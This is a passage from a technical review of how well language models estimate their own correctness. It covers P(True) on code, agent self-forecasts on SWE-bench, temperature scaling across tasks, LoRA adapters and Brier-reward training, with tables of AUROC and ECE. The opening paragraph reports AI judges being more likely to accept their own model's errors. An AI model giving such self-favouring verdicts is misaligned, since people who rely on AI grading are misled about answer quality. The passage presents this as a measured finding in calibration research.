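*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar effect in questions about medical images. Each judge saw six models' wrong answers, each in a fresh conversation that didn't reveal which model had written it. After adjusting for lenient judges and for errors that fool every judge, the paper found that judges were consistently more likely to accept their own model's errors. Placing answers in the assistant's turn can't have caused this, since the judges saw every answer in the same way. On TruthfulQA, using a second model as the judge may help less than these results suggest, because the misconceptions it tests are common in the text that all developers train on.

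### Judging finished code

In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) measured P(True) on programs from five tuned commercial models. The Python problems come from programming competitions, the Java problems are translated from a set of basic Python exercises, and the SQL problems ask for database queries. The table gives AUROC, with the share of correct programs in brackets.

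| Model | Python (1,055 problems) | Java (386) | SQL (270) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.815 (91%) | 0.616 (53%) | 0.695 (45%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.771 (87%) | 0.529 (51%) | 0.647 (45%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.830 (67%) | 0.548 (48%) | 0.749 (24%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.824 (56%) | 0.687 (57%) | 0.818 (29%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.752 (51%) | 0.640 (56%) | 0.687 (21%) |

The results on Python are far better than the 0.34 to 0.61 that Spiess and colleagues found for two older models without instruction tuning. P(True) also beat the average token probability in 12 of the 15 cases, whereas it usually did worse in the older models. The tuned models are also newer and the problems are different, so tuning is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

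On Java, P(True) was barely better than guessing for two of the models, even though the problems are easier than the Python ones. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's rigid boilerplate leaves less variety to learn from, which would explain the weakness of methods that compare samples better than it explains P(True). Many failures may instead have come from unclear instructions or faulty tests, which no judge could foresee by reading the program. That would fit the pass rates, since all five models passed between 48% and 57% of the Java problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than GPT-4o-mini. The competition problems, by contrast, vary widely in difficulty, which can raise AUROC as it does on arithmetic.

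Grouping samples by meaning works for code if the grouping is good enough. Bouchard and colleagues sampled ten more programs for each problem and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which ones would behave identically. Scores based on these groups had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 on Python, and one of them was the best method in 11 of the 15 cases. P(True) was the best in two of the other four and used a fraction of the compute.

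Smaller models vary just as much. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) tested three tuned models of about 3 billion parameters on Python problems. The correlation between P(True) and passing the tests was 0.84 for a Llama 3 model, 0.78 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.30 for a DeepSeek-R1 model. Phalod's DeepSeek-R1 model also judged its own answers poorly, but two cases are too few to show that this kind of training is the cause.

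### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent works through a task in many steps, calling tools and reading the results. One can ask it for a forecast before it finishes, which resembles P(IK), or for a verdict on the finished work, which resembles P(True). In the studies that follow, agents state their confidence as a percentage in their text output, so the calibration figures are weak evidence of how well calibrated the probability of "True" is.

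In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first had models forecast their success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most ranked the tasks better than chance, but newer and more capable models generally didn't rank them any better, except among the Claude models.

Models then chose whether to accept each of nine contracts in sequence. Each contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for a wrong one. Only half of the tasks were within the model's ability, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract and began to make a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and stayed near zero. Sonnet's AUROC didn't improve, so it had learned to be more selective without getting better at telling which tasks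 it could do.

AUROC can be misleading when it pools forecasts from different points in a task. Failed attempts tend to run long, so most late steps belong to failures, and a score that simply drops with every step will look informative. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's step-by-step forecasts in three simulated environments had AUROCs of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46. Training on the eventual outcomes raised them to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85, but a predictor using only the step number and output length got 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. With the influence of both removed, the trained model still got 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so it had learned more than step number and length.

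### Agents that review their finished work

Barkan and colleagues also tested ten model configurations on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix a reported problem in a real software project. They collected a confidence estimate after every tool call and another after the agent submitted its fix. Only four of the ten were significantly better at ranking their successes above their failures after submitting than after the first step, even though by then they had seen the code and written the solution. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

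Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had a fresh agent running on the same model as the worker estimate the chance of success. This reviewer examined the project either before the work or after it, with the finished patch in place. It could read files but not run tests. In a third condition, the reviewer had instructions to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The last column of the table gives the Brier score for always predicting the true success rate.

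| Model | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | AUROC, bug hunt | Brier, before | Brier, after | Brier, bug hunt | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Seeing the patch didn't improve the ranking for any model. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that it does harm, because a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. But the test used only 100 tasks, drawn from the harder SWE-bench Pro, and the differences are well within what chance could produce. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% intervals run from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The reviewing models were clearly overconfident, however. After reading the patches, they gave average estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%, while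 the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%.

Telling the models to look for bugs lowered ECE in all three, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by nearly the same amount on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12), so the instruction made it more pessimistic but hardly better at telling them apart. The other two models' estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones, as they would if judgement had improved, but neither difference was significant. No condition came close to beating the constant guess.

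GPT-5 had reached an AUROC of 0.99 on its own patches in the tests by Khullar and colleagues described earlier, so success on one set of patches is a poor guide to success on another. The tasks in SWE-bench Pro need changes to four files on average, and a reviewer that can't run the code has to spot what is missing. Repeated errors may also be part of the problem, as they are in trivia. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran coding agents on the same tasks several times and found that failures were often confident submissions of the same wrong fix. In that case, checking whether patches from repeated runs agree would only add to the false confidence.

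## Whether corrections learned on some tasks hold on others

A correction fitted on one task can keep ranking answers well on another while giving the wrong probabilities. This can happen when the share of correct answers differs between the tasks, because that share affects calibration but not AUROC, which measures how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one.

Suppose P(True) takes only two values, 0.8 and 0.4, and is perfectly calibrated on a task where 70% of the answers are right. Six-sevenths of the right answers and half of the wrong ones then get 0.8. Suppose these proportions stay the same on a harder task where only 20% of the answers are right.

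| Score | Right on the first task | Right on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 600 of 750 (80%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| 0.4 | 100 of 250 (40%) | 20 of 300 (7%) |

The AUROC is 0.68 on both tasks, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.43. To restore calibration, one has to change the log-odds of every score by the same amount, as in the earlier calculation for examples in the prompt:

$$\log\frac{0.2}{0.8} - \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx -2.23.$$

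This lowers a score of 0.8 to 0.30 and a score of 0.4 to 0.07. The Brier score falls from 0.34 to 0.15, slightly better than the 0.16 from always guessing the same probability.

Statisticians call this label shift. If right and wrong answers keep the same average scores on the new task, one can work out the new accuracy without marking any answers. On the first task, right answers have an average score of 0.743 and wrong answers 0.6. The average over all answers on the harder task is 0.629, a fifth of the way from 0.6 to 0.743, so a fifth of the answers must be right. But the assumption is strong, because a model may already give all its answers lower scores on a harder task, and the full correction would then push them too far down.

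*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained a small classifier on the internal activations of R1-Distill-Llama-8B to predict whether the model's answers to MATH problems were right. On GSM8K, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.04, about as good as one trained on GSM8K. On the much harder AIME competition problems, it had an AUROC of 0.76 and an ECE of 0.28. Compared with a classifier trained on AIME, its AUROC was only 0.04 lower, but its ECE was 0.18 worse.

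### A temperature fitted on another task

Temperature scaling cannot make the correction in the example above. The scores are already calibrated on the first task, so the best temperature there is 1, which changes nothing. On the harder task, no temperature can bring a score of 0.8 below 0.5. The best choice is an infinite temperature, which turns every score into 0.5 and removes the ranking. This gives a Brier score of 0.25, much worse than the score from always guessing 0.2.

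Something similar seems to happen with confidence stated in words. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. For Gemma3-4B it was 3.24 and 57.8, and for some other combinations the search reached its upper limit of 100. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks, so the models hardly adjusted to the difficulty. A temperature of 57.8 turns a stated 90% into 51%, which mostly compensates for low accuracy and would make the model seem to be guessing on a task it does well.

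A single temperature can carry over to other tasks if tuning has sharpened a model's probabilities by the same factor on all of them. In the 2022 RLHF test, a temperature of 2.5 worked across three evaluations. But this isn't reliable, since in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a DPO-tuned Mistral-7B remained overconfident on unfamiliar data after temperature scaling, especially in its most confident answers.

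More flexible corrections can make confidence estimates worse. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested one based on token probabilities. It had a low ECE on data similar to what it was fitted on, but did worse than the raw token probabilities when transferred between two sets of maths problems. Moving the answer into the user's message needs no fitting, but its effect also varies from task to task.

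### Training a base model to predict what it can answer

Kadavath and colleagues made the clearest early measurement of transfer, but they tested P(IK) rather than P(True). They added a new output to a 52B base model and trained the whole model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. For each question they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1. If 20 were right, the question entered the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". The model was not tuned as an assistant and was not shown a proposed answer, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about P(True).

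One version of the model was trained only on TriviaQA, and another was trained on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada and a set of Python functions from GitHub. Neither was trained on GSM8K, so it is the only task where both results measure transfer. In the table, a question counts as known if the model got it right in more than half of its attempts.

| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
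|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic results come closest to the calculation at the start. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic questions very well (AUROC 0.928), but its Brier score of 0.194 was worse than on trivia, where its ranking was weaker. If the log-odds for known and unknown questions followed bell curves of equal width, a calibrated score with the same AUROC would have a Brier score of about 0.11 or less. Miscalibration therefore probably accounts for nearly half of the actual Brier score.

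On Lambada, both ranking and calibration failed. The model gave uniformly low scores, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. Estimating accuracy from the average score would also be misleading here, since it would suggest that the model can't do the task. The low scores may reflect the unfamiliar format rather than the difficulty of the task, since a missing-word passage looks quite unlike a trivia question. Training on Lambada fixed most of the problem.

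The GSM8K results are the most relevant to a user with a new task, because the training never covered GSM8K. Adding three other tasks to the training data raised AUROC on it from 0.624 to 0.752, so more varied training improved the ranking. The Brier score improved too, but Kadavath and colleagues warn that it is misleading here, because the model gets most of the questions wrong and gives them low scores. Their calibration plots show that the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident, so broader training did not reliably correct its calibration.

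After training on trivia alone, larger models tended to have higher AUROCs on arithmetic, Lambada and the Python functions.

### What the training teaches

A confidence score could transfer because the model has learned something about its own knowledge, or because it has learned which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate these explanations using two 12B models with the same design but different pretraining data. They trained each model to predict P(IK) on TriviaQA, then compared its scores on questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right than on those that only the other got right (0.463 versus 0.408 for model A, and 0.477 versus 0.409 for model B).

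The differences are in the expected direction, but they are only about six percentage points. In a further test, models A and B were each trained on the record of what model A knew, and both reached an AUROC of 0.863. With model B's record, starting from model B did somewhat better than starting from model A, at 0.872 against 0.846. P(IK) apparently learned mostly the general difficulty of questions, with a smaller part specific to the model.

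P(IK) responded to information in the prompt, though the training had used only bare questions. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the 52B model gave a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. On GSM8K problems, P(IK) tended to be higher when the prompt contained more of a correct solution. Hints from the model's own failed attempts partly misled the model, raising P(IK) by a smaller amount, while hints for a different problem lowered it.

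A later study, *No Answer Needed* (2025), found that transfer depends heavily on the training set. It trained linear classifiers on models' activations to predict, from the question alone, whether the models would answer correctly, then tested each classifier on other datasets. Classifiers trained on any of the datasets did decently on new questions of the same kind. Those trained on questions about cities or notable people sometimes transferred well to other datasets, but those trained on other narrow sets often didn't. The directions the classifiers learned in the models' activations were mostly unrelated to one another, which suggests that some classifiers had learned cues peculiar to one dataset. Classifiers for Llama 3.3 70B, the larger model, transferred across the most pairs of datasets.

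### Small trained adapters

The supervised retraining of Qwen3-4B described in the last section covered all of the test tasks, so it can't show whether corrections transfer to new tasks. Kapoor and colleagues held whole tasks out of training when they trained a version of P(True) using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and adds a small number of new ones. The adapted model reads a question, a proposed answer, and a prompt asking whether the answer is correct, then replies with "i" for no or "ii" for yes.

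The experiment used base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. The training data were about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets on science, common sense, reading and mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues set aside 2,000 of these answers to fit a temperature. The main test was MMLU, which they did not use to train the adapter or fit the temperature, although MMLU questions could have been in the models' original training data.

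The adapter improved average AUROC and ECE across the six models on MMLU, both when the models chose an option and when they wrote their own answer. Training it on 1,000 graded answers helped almost as much as training it on 20,000. The chart pools base and chat versions, so it doesn't show whether the correction works better for one than the other.

Keeping the adapted model close to the original mainly improved calibration. Kapoor and colleagues penalized the model for changing the probabilities of the words in the answer. With the penalty, mean ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.108, while AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716.

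A small classifier trained on the models' frozen activations transferred less well than the adapter. When trained on multiple-choice questions, the classifier did poorly on answers the models wrote themselves. The adapter trained on multiple choice did better on written answers than the classifier trained on written answers. The subject of the questions mattered less than their format. The training data contained almost nothing on economics, government or other social sciences, but the adapter did about as well on those parts of MMLU as on the rest.

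Code was a harder test because none of the 16 datasets contained any. Kapoor and colleagues had three of the models solve 62 easy programming problems and compared the adapter's score with the plain True/False score. Both scores used a temperature fitted on the original mix of datasets.

| Model | Correct programs | AUROC, plain | AUROC, adapter | ECE, plain | ECE, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
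| Llama 2 7B (base) | 2 of 62 | 0.569 | 0.800 | 0.410 | 0.464 |
| Mistral 7B (base) | 17 of 62 | 0.662 | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.214 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 of 62 | 0.471 | 0.702 | 0.527 | 0.561 |

AUROC rose by about 0.2 in all three models, while ECE improved in only one. The Llama result can't show whether ranking improved, because two correct programs are far too few to measure AUROC. With 13 or 17 correct programs, chance would typically move AUROC by 0.08 or 0.09, so the Mistral gains are encouraging but not conclusive.

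The calibration figures resemble the opening example. Llama 2 7B solved 3% of the problems, so an ECE of 0.464 means the adapter gave its programs an average score of about 50%. Only 21% of the tuned Mistral's programs worked, but their average score was about 77% if the adapter was overconfident at every level. The adapter had learned to assign scores from a mixture of datasets on which these models did far better.

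Mistral is the only model here with results for both its base and tuned versions. The adapter removed most of the base version's calibration error on code but none of the tuned version's. If this held more widely, it would mean that tuning leaves an error that training on other tasks can't fix, but one pair of models and 62 problems are too few to establish that.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked how much the adapter relied on the answer. They replaced the models' answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original labels, so the adapter could learn only which questions the models tend to get wrong. The adapter still did about as well as the frozen classifier, though clearly worse than with the real answers. In another test, an adapted Mistral 7B was better at predicting which answers Llama 2 7B had got right than an adapted Llama 2 7B was. This supports the reading of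 the P(IK) results above, that the trained scores depend a good deal on the difficulty of the question and only partly on anything private to the model.

### Eliciting self-evaluation from 160 examples

A correction might require very little data if the base model already contains most of the information it needs. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with only 160 different prompts. However, they trained it to predict the scores another AI model would give its answers, not whether those answers were true.

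For each open-ended prompt, the model wrote an answer and then rated it from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 acted as the judge and rated the same answer. Training alternated between two steps. In the first, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for good answers and for predicting the judge's ratings. In the second, the researchers replaced the model's ratings with the judge's and trained the model only on the rating tokens, not on the answer. They repeated both steps 15 times over the same prompts.

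Zhang and colleagues define calibration as the closeness of the two sets of marks, $(1 - \text{MAE}/9)^2$, where MAE is the average absolute difference between them in points. Higher values are better, unlike with ECE. The table compares the model before training, with a few examples in its prompt, to the model after training. The training did not use Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Test prompts | GPT-5.4 as judge, before | After | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, before | After |
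|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.731 | 0.585 | 0.670 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.609 | 0.704 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.517 | 0.609 | 0.443 | 0.551 |
| WildBench | 0.504 | 0.609 | 0.430 | 0.564 |

The gains held on three benchmarks besides HelpSteer2, whose five-part scale the method uses. They were about as large or larger with a new judge, and they also held with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge and when the researchers repeated the training on Llama-3-8B-Base. The answers changed little on those three benchmarks, so easier answers can't explain most of the improvement.

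The scores before training are weaker evidence that the ability was "already there". Zhang and colleagues compare them with random guessing, but a better baseline would be a model that always gives the judge's average mark. If the judge's marks typically lie two points from their average, that model would score about 0.60 without evaluating its answers. The untrained Qwen model scored above this on two benchmarks and below it on the other two.

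After training, the model's predictions stayed close to the judge's marks at both ends of the scale as well as in the middle, which a constant guess couldn't achieve. The model had therefore learned to some degree to separate answers the judge marked high from those it marked low, but one can't tell how well without an AUROC. The results also don't show what happens when the judge fails to notice that a fluent answer is false, because the model would then get credit for predicting a high mark.

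### Rewarding accurate confidence

Recent work more often trains released assistant models to state their confidence, using reinforcement learning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced the reward on which most of these methods build. The model gives an answer and a confidence $c$, and $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is $z - (c-z)^2$, one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the confidence. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

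$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The best confidence is $c = p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. This grows with $p$, so the model also gains by finding better answers. Not every proper scoring rule rewards better answers in this way. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns $0.5 + \log 0.5 \approx -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

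Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of how confidence training transfers, in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 maths problems with five confidence-training methods, then tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions, including TriviaQA, HotpotQA and logic puzzles. The starting model was already an assistant, although they call it "Base", so the other questions were held out from the confidence training but not necessarily from the model's earlier training.

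They also tried adding a stage of SFT before the reinforcement learning, because Qwen3-8B almost never states a confidence below 0.5, even for wrong answers, and reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and gave each solution a confidence halfway between the problem's success rate and the solution's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40 of the 50 were right, a right solution got 0.9 and a wrong one got 0.4. They then picked equal numbers of solutions at each confidence level.

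The table gives averages over the eight datasets in each group. "Brier reward" is the reward described above, and "separate rewards" is Ma and colleagues' method, discussed earlier.

| Training | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Qwen3-8B | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
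| SFT stage only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Brier reward | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| SFT stage, then Brier reward | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| Separate rewards | 0.782 | 0.122 | 0.681 | 0.324 |
| SFT stage, then separate rewards | 0.851 | 0.104 | 0.728 | 0.173 |

The Brier reward raised AUROC by 0.105 on maths but by only 0.037 on the other tasks. It lowered ECE by about 0.20 on maths and 0.16 on the other tasks, so the gain in calibration shrank less than the gain in ranking. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave nearly the same results.

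Results on two of the datasets show that AUROC is a poor guide to calibration. After training with the Brier reward, the model got 91% of the MATH-500 problems right, with an AUROC of 0.76 and an ECE of 0.08. On PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, it got 21% right, with an AUROC of 0.77 and an ECE of 0.48. It ranked its answers about equally well on both datasets, but its average confidence on PopQA was still around 70%.

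The SFT stage alone nearly halved ECE on the other tasks but made the ranking worse, so the model had mostly become less confident in general. This improved calibration on hard datasets but worsened it on easy ones. On GSM8K, where the model was right 95% of the time, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31. The model probably learned to expect half its answers to be right because its training data had equal numbers of examples at every confidence level, for an average confidence of about one half. Correcting this for GSM8K would require adding about 2.9 to the log-odds, the reverse of the correction at the start of this section.

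An SFT stage followed by training with the Brier reward worked better than either stage alone, partly because the model's average confidence then tracked dataset difficulty more closely. Across the eight maths datasets, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 with the Brier reward alone to 0.96 with both stages. Across the other eight datasets, it rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

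Whether a method seems to transfer can depend on the measure. *CALIBER* (2026) also trained models' stated confidence on maths and tested it on TriviaQA, on the difficult factual questions of SimpleQA, and on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA. With a 7B model, its method had the best ECE and tied for the best AUROC. With a 30B model, a competing method had a better ECE and Brier score, but *CALIBER*'s had a much better AUROC.

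Wang and colleagues trained their models on 37,000 maths problems. On their maths datasets, the SFT stage followed by the Brier reward had an average Brier score of 0.128, better than the 0.193 that always stating the model's true accuracy on each dataset would have scored. On the other tasks, the best of the ten reinforcement-learning versions scored 0.217, worse than the 0.207 that these constant guesses would have scored. The constant guesses have the advantage of using the accuracy on each dataset, which a user could estimate only by marking some answers.
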